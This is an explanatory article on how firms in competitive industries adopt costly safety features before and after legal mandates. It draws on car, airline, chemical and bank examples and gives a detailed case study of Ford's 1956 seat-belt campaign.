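# Adoption of Costly Safety Features in Competitive Industries Before and After Mandates

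## What counts as a costly safety feature

Safety features lower the chance that a product or a workplace will hurt someone, or limit the damage when something goes wrong. They usually cost money, so a firm that adds them before the law requires it, while its rivals do not, has to raise its prices, accept a lower profit or find buyers who want them. Carmakers, airlines, chemical companies and banks have all faced the choice of whether to do this, and in each industry governments settled part of it by law. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of the same choice.

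Voluntary adoption means fitting or paying for a safety feature that no law requires. A mandate is a legal requirement that every firm in a market meet a safety standard. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has paid engineers since the 1970s to take vehicles apart and price each piece of safety equipment. Simons (2024) combined those studies in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* and estimated that equipment covered by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) added $2,428 to the cost of the average 2019 passenger car, about 9% of its price. He classed $824 of that as voluntary.

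To separate voluntary adoption from adoption caused by regulation, Simons took the share of cars that had a feature just before the regulator proposed a rule, and assumed that this share would have stayed the same without the rule. This probably understates voluntary adoption where a feature was already spreading. It may also overstate it, because it treats early adoption by carmakers that expected a rule as voluntary.

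### The forms of cost

Parts are the easiest cost to see. Simons estimated that seat belts add about $206 to the cost of a car and frontal air bags add $365. These are unit costs, meaning the amount a safety feature adds to the cost of one car, flight, plant or loan. Unit costs tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience, and Simons allowed for this in his estimates.

A firm pays the one-off cost of a safety feature, such as a car's air bag, once, at design or sale. Recurring costs, such as maintenance, come up again every year or with every use. Managers can cut a recurring cost in each new budget, and the effects of a cut may take years to appear. At the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City, an internal report in 2002 traced equipment problems to a decade of reduced maintenance spending, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical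 accidents.

Staff and training are recurring costs too. After BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries in 1999, its Texas City refinery went from two control-room operators to one for the area where an explosion later occurred. In some industries, labor accounts for most of the cost of safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration expected compliance with its 1992 rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, to cost about $889 million a year for the first five years and about $406 million a year for the next five. Most of the work consisted of writing procedures, training employees and carrying out inspections.

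The same rule also imposes delay. A plant must complete a safety review before it starts up new or modified equipment, and the equipment earns nothing until the review is done.

Lost performance is a cost that the user may bear long after the sale. In 2009 NHTSA required car roofs to be stronger, which tends to make cars heavier and increase their fuel use. The Truth About Cars' *New NHTSA Rollover Rules* (2009) reported NHTSA's forecast of about $54 per vehicle in design costs and another $15 to $62 in fuel. NHTSA has since included the fuel cost of added weight when totaling the costs of its standards.

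The roof rule also illustrates the difference between ex-ante cost, predicted before a rule takes effect, and ex-post cost, measured afterwards. Simons later put the stronger roof at about $103 and 35 pounds per passenger car, in 2019 dollars. Inflation accounts for only about $10 of the gap between $54 and $103, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things.

Capital is a costly safety feature for banks. It is the money that a bank's shareholders have put into the business or left there, and it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Capital funds loans like any other money, so it is only loosely true to call it idle, as people sometimes do. But a bank that must have more capital can make fewer loans for each dollar its shareholders supply, and the cost is the lending it forgoes.

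All of these are gross costs, and safety spending can also save money. OSHA expected its chemical rule to save firms about $720 million a year at first and $1.44 billion a year later, through less property damage, fewer stoppages and better productivity. It expected most of the affected industries to save more than they spent in the second five years. Yet when the agency surveyed existing practice, it found no industry that already complied in full. Either firms were passing up a profit or the consultants behind the forecast overestimated the savings.

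### Who benefits

A seat belt protects the car's buyer or the buyer's passengers, so the seller can charge for that protection, up to the buyer's willingness to pay (the most he or she would pay for the feature). Ford offered belts as a $9 option on its 1956 cars (The Henry Ford, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, 1956), and one new-car buyer in seven ordered them (Ronan, *Seat Belts*, 1979), so at least that many thought belts were worth the price. The buyer is not always the person at risk, however. An airline, for example, buys the aircraft, and its passengers and crew fly in it.

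Although workers do not buy the product, they could in principle demand higher pay for dangerous work, which would give their employer a reason to make it safer. OSHA concluded that this pressure was too weak because workers often lack information about the risk and cannot easily move to another job, and because part of the cost of an injury falls on the rest of society. Workers' compensation insurance did not make up for this, since employers' premiums did not reflect the danger of a particular workplace. The law also barred most employees from suing their employers.

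External harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, such as neighbours of a chemical plant who have no dealings with it. According to OSHA, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, many of them residents of the surrounding neighbourhoods. A bank failure can spread harm further, to other banks, borrowers who lose access to credit and taxpayers who fund a rescue.

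Many features protect several groups. Better brakes help both the driver and pedestrians, who have no say in what the driver buys. A feature can therefore be worth its cost to society and still be a poor investment for the firm. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the agency's standards produced $17.3 trillion in benefits from 1968 to 2019, at a cost of roughly $1 trillion. The agency was evaluating its own standards, and the benefits include a money value for lost quality of life. Even if it overstated the benefits fivefold, they would still exceed the costs, but carmakers received little of that value as revenue.

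### What a mandate can fix

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts safety rules by whether they require a firm to take an action or achieve a result, and by whether they address one cause of harm or the whole problem.

The simplest kind of rule requires a specific device or action, such as a particular type of valve or equipment inspections at fixed intervals. Inspectors can easily check compliance, but a firm that finds a better method cannot use it without a waiver.

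Other rules set a performance level and leave the design to the firm. The 2009 roof standard required the roof of a vehicle weighing up to 6,000 pounds to withstand three times the vehicle's weight. The U.S. Congress had steered the car regulator toward such rules in the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which defined a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance that is practicable, meets the need for safety and provides objective criteria. This approach gives engineers more freedom if someone can devise a reliable test.

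It is difficult to write one technical standard for all chemical plants because plants differ, and difficult to judge them by their accident records because a plant can run for years without a disaster and still be dangerous. A management-based rule instead requires each firm to run a documented safety process and leaves the technical choices to the firm. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gave the approach its standard description. Under OSHA's rule, for example, a company must analyse the hazards of each process, write operating procedures, train its staff, investigate incidents and audit its own compliance at least every three years. The regulator does not need to know which valve is right for every plant, but it needs inspectors who can tell a working safety programme from good paperwork. The National Academies list a shortage of that expertise among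 the main weaknesses of such rules.

Bank regulators have gone further and let firms calculate the number that the law limits, an arrangement called a self-assessed standard. The main international rule for banks sets required capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a factor for its risk. If the required share is 8% and a $100 loan has a factor of 50%, the loan counts as $50 and the bank needs $4 of capital against it. If the bank's own model supports a factor of 25%, the bank needs only $2 for the same loan. Lowering the measured requirement without lowering the risk it is meant to track is called regulatory arbitrage. Not every reduction is arbitrage, since the bank's model may be the more accurate one, but an outsider will often struggle to tell.

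Firms are also subject to more general laws before any specific mandate arrives. US employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and people who suffer harm can often sue. The 1966 Act preserved such lawsuits even against carmakers that met every standard. Voluntary adoption is therefore rarely free of legal pressure. The National Academies caution, though, that firms may discount the threat of liability, because they do not expect an accident or because bankruptcy would limit what they had to pay.

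### Four industries

Cars have the longest record of features that firms first sold as options and later had to fit. In the 1950s Ford promoted safety while General Motors, its larger rival, argued against seat belts. The first federal standards took effect at the start of 1968. Much of the later dispute was about passive restraints, devices such as air bags that protect occupants without their having to do anything.

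Competition among US airlines increased while the safety regulator stayed in place. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airlines' fares and routes from 1938 to 1978, according to *Deregulation*, by the congressional audit office (GAO). A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety*. Congress ended the controls on fares and routes but was concerned about the side effects, so it ordered a study of them, the Department of Transportation's *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act* (1980). Aircraft manufacturers compete in a separate market, where the customers are airlines.

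Chemical companies and oil refiners run plants where a rare accident can kill many people. After Bhopal, US trade and professional bodies published guidance on preventing large releases, and some firms followed it. By the time OSHA issued its rule, compliance with some provisions exceeded 75% at some sites, and larger firms generally complied more than smaller ones.

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that central bank governors set up at the end of 1974, created an international capital standard for banks. Its 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. One motive was stability. Another, according to *History of the Basel Committee* from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the group, was that differences between national rules had put some banks at a competitive disadvantage. In 1996 the Committee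 first let banks use their own models for part of the capital calculation.

| Year | Event | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Ford advertises seat belts and other safety features | Cars |
| 1966 | Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | Cars |
| 1978 | Congress votes to phase out federal control of airline fares and routes | Airlines |
| 1984 | Toxic gas escapes from a pesticide plant in Bhopal | Chemicals |
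| 1988 | The Basel Committee releases its first capital accord | Banks |
| 1992 | OSHA issues its process safety rule | Chemicals |
| 2005 | An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery kills 15 people and injures 180 | Oil refining |
| 2018 and 2019 | Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crash, killing 346 people | Aircraft |

Researchers return to these cases because they are so well documented. For Texas City alone, the Chemical Safety Board interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. But such records usually exist only because of a disaster or a long political fight, so the cases are not a random sample of safety decisions. Even the figures for cars are skewed in this way. Simons left out equipment that every new car already had by 1965, such as the horn and windscreen wipers, and newer features such as blind-spot warning, for which NHTSA had not proposed a rule. His totals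 therefore largely omit safety features that a whole industry adopted without a law, and his finding that about a third of the cost was voluntary applies only to features that regulators eventually took up.

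## How a firm decides when no law applies

When no law requires a safety feature, a carmaker's profit from fitting it depends on three amounts, each measured per car. The unit cost, c, is what the carmaker spends to fit the feature. The price premium, w, is the extra amount buyers will pay for a car with the feature. The avoided cost, a, is what the carmaker itself expects to save because accidents become rarer or milder, including compensation to victims, insurance premiums and lost future sales. The carmaker gains from fitting the feature if w + a is greater than c.

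Suppose that c is $100, w is $50 and a is $20. The carmaker loses $30 on every car it fits with the feature. If the feature also spares pedestrians $90 of uncompensated harm per car, the total benefit is $160 for a cost of $100. The carmaker still loses $30 per car because it gains nothing from the harm pedestrians avoid.

Firms often choose how much safety to provide, not just whether to provide it. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, models this choice for an airline. He writes S for the chance that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) for the cost of prevention per flight, and D for what a crash costs the airline. The airline's expected safety cost per flight is e(S) + (1 − S)D. Each further gain in safety costs more than the last, so this total falls at first and then rises. It is lowest where the next small gain costs as much as it saves in crash losses. For example, if a crash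 would cost the airline $200 million, a measure that prevents one crash per 100 million flights is worth $2 a flight to it. An airline should provide at least the lowest-cost level of safety even if passengers pay nothing extra for it. It will provide more only if they pay higher fares.

### Adding a rival

The premium w also depends on what competitors do. A carmaker that raises its price alone may lose customers to a cheaper rival. If both fit the feature, those customers have no cheaper car to switch to, and both firms can recover more of the cost.

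The table uses invented numbers for two identical firms, A and B, with c at $100 and a at $20 throughout. Each pair gives the change in profit per car, in dollars, for A then B, compared with neither firm adopting. If only B adopts, the two figures for only A adopting swap places.

| Case | w if one adopts | w if both adopt | Neither adopts | Only A adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
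| Adoption pays anyway | $110 | $110 | 0, 0 | +30, 0 | +30, +30 |
| Adoption pays only if both adopt | $50 | $95 | 0, 0 | −30, 0 | +15, +15 |
| Adoption never pays privately | $30 | $30 | 0, 0 | −50, 0 | −50, −50 |

When a safety feature is profitable without a mandate, each firm does better by fitting it, whatever its rival does. A mandate then changes little, although it may speed adoption by a firm that has misjudged its customers.

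When adoption is profitable only if both firms adopt, each will adopt only if it expects the other to. If both adopt, each earns an extra $15 a car, but neither gains if both hold back. Under a mandate, each firm knows its rival will adopt, so both may welcome it. A believable joint promise could also work, unless a firm that holds back wins customers from one that adopts. Suppose those customers are worth $25 a car. Each firm would then break the promise, since $25 is more than $15, and neither would gain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding rule is one way out of it.

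When adoption is never profitable for a firm, a mandate costs each firm $50 a car, so both firms have reason to oppose it. The mandate can still be a good rule if the feature spares pedestrians $90 of harm a car, because the total benefit is then $140 against a cost of $100. If it spares them only $10, the total benefit is $60 and the mandate wastes $40 a car.

A firm can also gain from adopting because its rival does not. Savage shows that two airlines with identical safety will compete on price until their profits disappear. If one is safer and more expensive, cautious passengers pay the higher fare, the rest take the cheaper flight, and both airlines make money. For this to work, the most cautious passengers must value safety roughly twice as much as the least cautious. Yet most mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and they rarely mention safety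 in their advertising. Savage's main explanation is that passengers cannot tell which airlines are safer.

### Why buyers may pay too little

Passengers can easily compare fares and timetables, but even specialists struggle to estimate one airline's crash risk. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and many have such odd causes that it is unclear whether the airline was at fault. If passengers could not distinguish between airlines at all, no airline could charge for extra safety, and each would cut safety to the level that minimised its own costs. Savage sees no sign that this has happened, and suggests that passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline even if they cannot rank the others.

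Buyers who have the facts may still give a rare risk too little weight. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the risk of a fatal accident was about 1%, and the risk of a disabling injury was about 33%. A motorist who thinks about one trip at a time can easily dismiss these dangers, and belts can seem unnecessary after every safe trip without one.

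The same researchers gave 79 volunteers, most of them students, either the odds for a single trip or the odds for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Of those who saw the lifetime odds, 39% expected to wear belts more often, while about 10% of the others expected to change their habits. More of the lifetime group also supported compulsory belts or air bags, 78% against 54%. But each group also read a statement that argued for or against wearing belts, so the odds alone may not explain the difference. The researchers also measured intentions, not behaviour.

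An earlier experiment of theirs avoided that problem. Players in a farm-management game could pay $500 to insure against each of several hazards with the same expected loss. Only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, and with it the farm, while 73% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980.

People take some rare dangers seriously. Savage cites a survey in which commercial aviation inspired more dread than any of 29 other common risks, including handguns and motorcycles. Dread may make passengers willing to pay more for safe flying in general, but an airline cannot collect that money unless it can show it is safer than its rivals.

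Some buyers understand the risk and dislike the device. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, tried to explain why fewer than 20% of American car occupants wore seat belts, which studies had found highly effective. The economists Thaler and Rosen had argued that leaving a belt off could be sensible, because they valued the benefit of a lap belt at about $10 a year and thought the time spent buckling and unbuckling it could easily be worth more. Arnould and Grabowski put the benefit of a lap and shoulder belt at $38 to $78 a year, in 1975 dollars, which they judged to be worth more than the time. They concluded that motorists were not making an informed choice and were probably ignoring a small risk.

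Warner (1982) faults Arnould and Grabowski for dismissing discomfort too readily, in his chapter *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints* in *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles*, a background paper for the US Congress. The objection has some force. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, $38 to $78 a year is 13 to 26 cents an hour, and a motorist might well give up that much to avoid an irritating strap.

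The cause of a low w affects what a mandate can achieve. If motorists underestimate the danger, w is lower than the belt's real value to them, and a law may correct their mistake if they then wear the belt. If they find belts unpleasant, the low w reflects a real drawback, and making carmakers fit belts does not remove it. Passive restraints at least spare people the effort of buckling up. Arnould and Grabowski found that replacing manual belts with automatic ones would bring benefits far above the cost, but their results for air bags were much more mixed.

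### Money, bankruptcy and reputation

Two firms that face the same buyers and the same risks may still choose differently because one is short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, points to several theories that could explain this. In the simplest, a firm pays for prevention now but avoids the accidents later. If it cannot borrow enough to cover the gap, it may skip a feature even though w + a exceeds c.

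Limited liability can weaken a company's incentive to invest in safety. If an accident would cost $500 million and shareholders have only $50 million left in the business, they can lose no more than that $50 million. Without insurance, the other $450 million falls on creditors and victims. As the company approaches bankruptcy, its shareholders have less to lose from a cut in safety.

Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, note that a failing airline still has a financial reason to avoid accidents, because another airline usually buys it and an accident lowers the sale price. They conclude that theory cannot settle whether lower profits make a firm less safe. In Rose's data, lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly among smaller airlines.

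A firm may also protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how customers could enforce a promise of quality without the courts. In their model, buyers discover a product's quality only after paying for it. If the firm has cheated them, they tell everyone else, and nobody buys from it again. The threat of losing customers does not deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the firm then has no future profit to lose. The firm keeps its promise only if the price is far enough above cost that the profits from continued sales outweigh the one-time gain from cheating.

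Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large that margin must be. In the notation used here, a feature that buyers cannot see before purchase needs a premium of

w = c(1 + r),

where r is the interest rate for one production period. If a $100 feature faces an annual rate of 5%, buyers must pay at least $105. At $100, the firm would do better to leave the feature out, collect the premium for a year and close down.

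Safety is a harder case, as Shapiro noted, because buyers may not detect a poor safety feature even after they own it. If d is the chance in each period that they learn the truth, his formula becomes

w = c(1 + r/d).

With a 1% chance of discovery each year, the $100 feature needs a premium of $600. Few buyers would pay that, even if they valued the feature at well over $100.

Financial trouble makes a firm's reputation less valuable to it. A firm that urgently needs cash cares less about later sales, which has the same effect as a higher r, and a firm about to close has no later sales. Klein and Leffler show that if buyers know when a firm will stop trading, no premium can keep it honest, because buyers will expect it to cheat in its last period, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the present.

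Buyers must also be able to tell whether a high price reflects a high profit margin or just high costs. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, criticise Klein and Leffler's model for assuming that buyers know this. They suggest that a good firm can prove its margin through conspicuous spending, which is also how Klein and Leffler saw advertising. Real customers forgive more easily than those in the model. According to research that Savage cites, an American airline that had a crash between 1960 and 1985 typically lost only about 10 to 15% of one month's demand.

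### Product liability

Courts can make companies pay for injuries that a better design would have prevented. For cars, the landmark case was *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, established the crashworthiness doctrine.

Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. The steering shaft was one solid piece that ran from just ahead of the front tires to directly in front of the driver. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safe in a collision, because collisions were not part of a car's intended use. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument in another case in 1966, and the trial court in Larsen's case accepted it too.

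The Eighth Circuit called that view "much too narrow and unrealistic". It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. A carmaker could therefore foresee collisions and had to take reasonable care, given the technology of the day, to limit the injuries they caused. It did not have to build a crash-proof car, and it would owe damages only for the extra injury its design caused. The court assumed a defect for the purposes of the appeal and sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair's design was negligent. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later described *Larsen* as the primary authority for the rule.

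An invented example shows how such a ruling enters the model. Suppose a safer steering column costs $100 and prevents one serious injury for every 2,000 cars, and each injury costs the driver $200,000. The benefit is then $100 a car. If the courts recognise no duty, a is zero. If one injured driver in five sues and recovers the full loss, a is $20. If all of them do, a is $100, which covers the cost of the column. But buyers who could count on full compensation would have less reason to pay extra for the column, so w would fall as a rose.

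Many injured people never sue, and those who do must show which injuries came from the design and which from the crash itself. Insurance can further weaken a firm's incentive to improve safety. Moses and Savage report that insurers usually set airline premiums by the record of the whole industry, so an airline that improves its own safety may save little on premiums.

### The case against a mandate

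If buyers understood the risks and firms paid for all the harm they did to others, w + a would equal the full benefit of a feature. Firms would then adopt only the features worth their cost. Savage uses a version of this as a benchmark, in which every level of safety is sold at cost and each passenger buys more until the next improvement costs more than it is worth to them.

A safety mandate can do harm. Savage points out that a minimum standard removes the cheapest and riskiest flights, so some passengers can no longer afford to fly. If they drive instead, they may be in more danger, since flying is much safer than travelling by road.

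In Shapiro's model, a higher minimum standard hurts buyers who would have chosen something cheaper. But it also lowers the price of high-quality products, because a firm saves less by cheating when the worst legal product is better. In the example with a 1% chance of discovery, the firm needs a margin of $500 above the cost of its $100 feature to stay honest. If the law already requires $40 worth of that safety, and inspectors can enforce it, the required margin falls to $300.

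The case for relying on buyers and courts is strongest when accidents are common enough for buyers to learn from, the buyer is the person at risk, and the firm can pay for the damage. A rare disaster that harms outsiders and bankrupts the company meets none of these conditions. Moses and Savage do not think insurance and lawsuits are enough even for airlines, and they cite research that favours combining liability and regulation. Inspectors can act before an accident, while the firm still has money to spend on prevention, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm a reason to do more than regulations require. The 1966 car-safety Act subjected American carmakers to both regulation and liability.

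## Whether safety sells: Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford made safety a main theme of the advertising for its 1956 cars and dropped it within months. Many people in the American car industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. A decade later, Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that carmakers still cited the 1956 Ford as proof that speed sold cars and safety did not. If they were right, buyers would pay almost nothing extra for a safer car, and few safety features would spread without a law.

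Ronan argued in 1979 that safety had sold well. He wrote under contract to NHTSA, the car safety regulator, which had reason to welcome evidence against the carmakers. Much of his account of the campaign also comes from overlapping sources: Ford's own statements, two doctoral dissertations and Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry.

### Nash's unused belts

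The slogan also drew on an earlier failure. In 1949 Nash, a smaller carmaker, installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. When it checked a year later, people had used only about 1,000 of them. George Romney, who later ran Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, American Motors left belts out of its 1956 cars because the public had called them a "nuisance".

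But Nash supplied the belts with reclining seats and did not sell them as safety equipment. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969) describes a billboard of an elderly woman asleep in one of these seats, held in place by a belt. Some owners did not know they had belts, and others complained that the belts were out of reach under the seat. Nash's experience is good evidence that people ignore a belt nobody has explained to them, but we can infer little from it about what they would pay for one.

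### Ford's package

Ford had studied crash injuries since 1951. It also followed research at Cornell University, which found that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many motorists believed that being thrown out was safer. In 1955 Ford compared 81 cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them, matched by the type and speed of their accidents, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

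Robert McNamara, head of the Ford Division, used such findings to win approval for a package called Lifeguard. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a mirror with a backing to hold broken glass, and a steering wheel designed to give way slowly under the driver's chest. Seat belts were optional, as was padding for the instrument panel and sun visors.

Ford left seat belts optional partly because of their cost, which Ronan puts at about $5 a belt, or $25 for a car with five. Ford expected to sell more than 1.5 million cars, so belts for all of them would have cost at least $37.5 million, and the company did not know whether customers wanted them.

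Sources differ on what buyers paid for seat belts. Ronan says a pair for the front seat cost about $30 installed. That fits the $9 option price if $9 bought one belt, as Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts* reports, because two belts would cost $18 and Ford dealers charged $12 to install a pair.

Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it, about $7.3 million, for safety. That was less than $5 for each car it sold. In one live television test, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Dealers received brochures with pictures of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets, made by General Motors (GM). Ford also offered its safety specifications to any carmaker that wanted them. This gave away a technical lead, but rivals who took up the offer would have helped persuade the public.

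### What buyers ordered

In November 1956 Ford compared orders for its safety options with the first-year record of other options. The table adds a second, lower count of belt orders that Ronan also reports.

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11 to 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
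| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Ford said that no option in its history had caught on so fast. That was true of padding, but seat belts caught on more slowly than automatic transmission. The comparison also favors both safety options, because automatic transmission and power steering cost far more.

The higher figure for belts, one buyer in seven, is Ford's own. The lower comes from a count that found belts in 11.2% of 1956 models. Ronan does not explain the difference. *Unsafe at Any Speed hits bookstores*, on the History channel's website, gives a much lower figure, saying that 2% of Ford buyers took a $27 belt option.

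McNamara's 1956 testimony to Congress makes the 2% figure hard to believe. He said that buckle manufacturers were used to supplying about 50 a month, and that Ford needed 1,000 a day. That was enough to put two belts in each of 500 cars a day, or roughly one in eight of the 4,000 or so cars the Ford Division sold daily that year. Dealers still ran short, and some customers who wanted belts may have gone without.

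Padding was more popular than belts even though it cost $16. Unlike a belt, it needed no buckling. Some motorists also feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, but the Cornell researchers found fire in only 0.2% of injury accidents and submersion in 0.3%. Other complaints had more substance. *Consumer Reports* found that every brand of belt it tested stained cloth to some degree.

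Surveys also encouraged Ford. At the Chicago car show, 31% of those who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. An advertising agency had sent John Crawford to the city's car show to see what interested people. He later told Gringhuis that visitors kicked tires and admired the styling but hardly mentioned safety until researchers in white coats questioned them in the lobby. He suspected that they gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The orders are better evidence of demand than the survey answers because the customers who placed them paid.

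### What happened to sales

Ford's share of the market rose slightly in 1956. The table gives shares of new-car registrations from Ronan's report.

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Motor Company, all brands | 27.6% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Ford brand | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet brand | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Every large carmaker had a bad year in 1956. Ronan reports that factory sales fell by 25.5% at Ford and 26.6% across the industry. But his production totals imply an industry decline of only about 15%, so the registration shares are more reliable for comparing Ford with its rivals.

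The same record can be presented as a disaster, as Robert Lacey did in his 1986 history of Ford. Lacey, whom Weingroff quotes, says that motorists took all the safety features as a sign that Fords were more likely to crash, and that Chevrolet widened its sales advantage by nearly 300%. Chevrolet's lead did more than triple, but only from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. According to Weingroff, the industry concluded that "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars."

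Chevrolet's gain came largely from other GM brands. GM as a whole had 50.8% of registrations in both years. An internal Ford review in 1966 found that Chevrolet had gained 2.8 points in the 1956 model year, while Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac together had lost 2.7. Ford's share was flat, and the review called the safety campaign a success. Gringhuis disagreed, because Chevrolet was the Ford car's direct competitor and had pulled ahead of it.

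Neither side can separate the campaign's effect on sales from the effects of other changes. Chevrolet had restyled its cars and had a popular new V-8 engine, while Ford's cars looked much as they had in 1955. Ford might have done worse without the campaign. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than expected, or about 14% of the division's sales. In a Ford questionnaire, 14% of buyers also named safety as their most important motive. The officials may have counted all of those buyers as extra sales, although many would have bought a Ford anyway.

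Ford had also increased its total advertising, which could have helped sales whatever the message. Its rivals advertised safety too. GM ran a series of advertisements called "The Key to Greater Safety", and Pontiac promised both the greatest "go" and the greatest safety.

In 1957, Ford restyled its cars, went back to advertising looks and performance, and overtook Chevrolet. This suggests that styling mattered more than safety to most buyers. The 1956 safety campaign had not driven customers away, but it did not make up for a dated design.

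### General Motors and the end of the campaign

Chevrolet began to pull ahead of Ford in late December 1955. In late January Ford's senior managers told their public relations department to play down safety, and new advertisements followed in March. By late summer Ford's advertising did not mention safety. The company kept the Lifeguard equipment on its 1957 cars, according to Ronan, though University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) says Ford scrapped the package.

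Ford executives blamed falling sales for the end of the campaign, while others blamed GM, which publicly opposed seat belts. GM's engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, refused to help pay for Cornell's research, to which Ford and Chrysler together gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, said that nobody knew whether belts were any good. He pointed to an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a falling cage, with window-washers' belts across their stomachs, and found internal injuries.

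Gandelot also chaired a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association that wrote a report against belts in 1955. The committee said it would be unethical for its engineers to recommend belts before they knew whether belts helped or harmed people in major collisions. It also said carmakers could not legally justify offering them, even as an option. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the findings, and the association never published the report. Ronan took this account from an October 1955 magazine article.

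GM feared that any mention of danger would hurt its own sales, according to the University of Illinois Archives. If reminders of crashes made people less keen to buy any car, Ford's campaign could reduce GM's sales even if no customer switched to Ford.

The claim that GM privately made Ford stop rests on weaker evidence. Nader wrote that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, Harlow Curtice, telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales to object. He also wrote that GM appealed to senior Ford executives who had once worked at GM, including Ford's chairman, Ernest Breech. Ronan repeats this but cites only Nader for the details. Ford changed course a few weeks after the reported call, but losing ground to Chevrolet would explain the timing equally well. Many older Ford executives had opposed the campaign from the start because they thought talk of accidents was bad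 for business, so they may not have needed persuading.

### Why rivals offered belts

The dates cast doubt on Ronan's claim that Ford's advertising forced GM to offer seat belts in late 1955. Chrysler had announced optional belts in April. Weingroff reports that the September issue of *Public Safety*, the National Safety Council's magazine, already listed them for GM's Buick. Ford's first Lifeguard advertisements did not appear until September 18. GM had spent two years developing its belts, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*. It may have known of Ford's plans, but it did not start developing belts in response to the advertisements.

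Carmakers also faced pressure from outside the industry. Doctors' and surgeons' associations had called for belts, and at least one insurer cut premiums by 10% for drivers who installed two or more. A mid-1955 bill in the House of Representatives would have required belts in vehicles used for interstate commerce. It failed, but McNamara had warned his colleagues that the government would soon step in if carmakers did not act.

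Many of the belts on sale were also substandard. *Consumer Reports* tested 39 brands in 1956, and 26 failed to meet minimum standards, including belts sold as options for Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A buyer could not judge a belt's strength by looking at it, and the manufacturers' association had opposed an early attempt to write a common standard.

Ronan estimates that 5 to 7% of all buyers of 1956 cars ordered belts, about half the rate among Ford buyers. Ford's advertising probably explains some of the difference, although people who already wanted belts may have been more likely to choose a Ford.

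### Whether belts would have become standard

Ronan believes that Ford's retreat delayed progress for almost a decade, until shortly before the 1966 Safety Act, and that the delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That number is ten times the 20,000 lives a year that Ford estimated universal belts would save. The calculation depends on every car on the road having belts from the start, including cars built years earlier, and on people wearing them.

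Ford's orders give little support to the idea that safety sells. At least 86% of buyers did not get seat belts during what was then the industry's most expensive safety campaign. More buyers might have ordered belts in later years, as they became familiar and supplies improved, but Ford ended the campaign too soon to tell.

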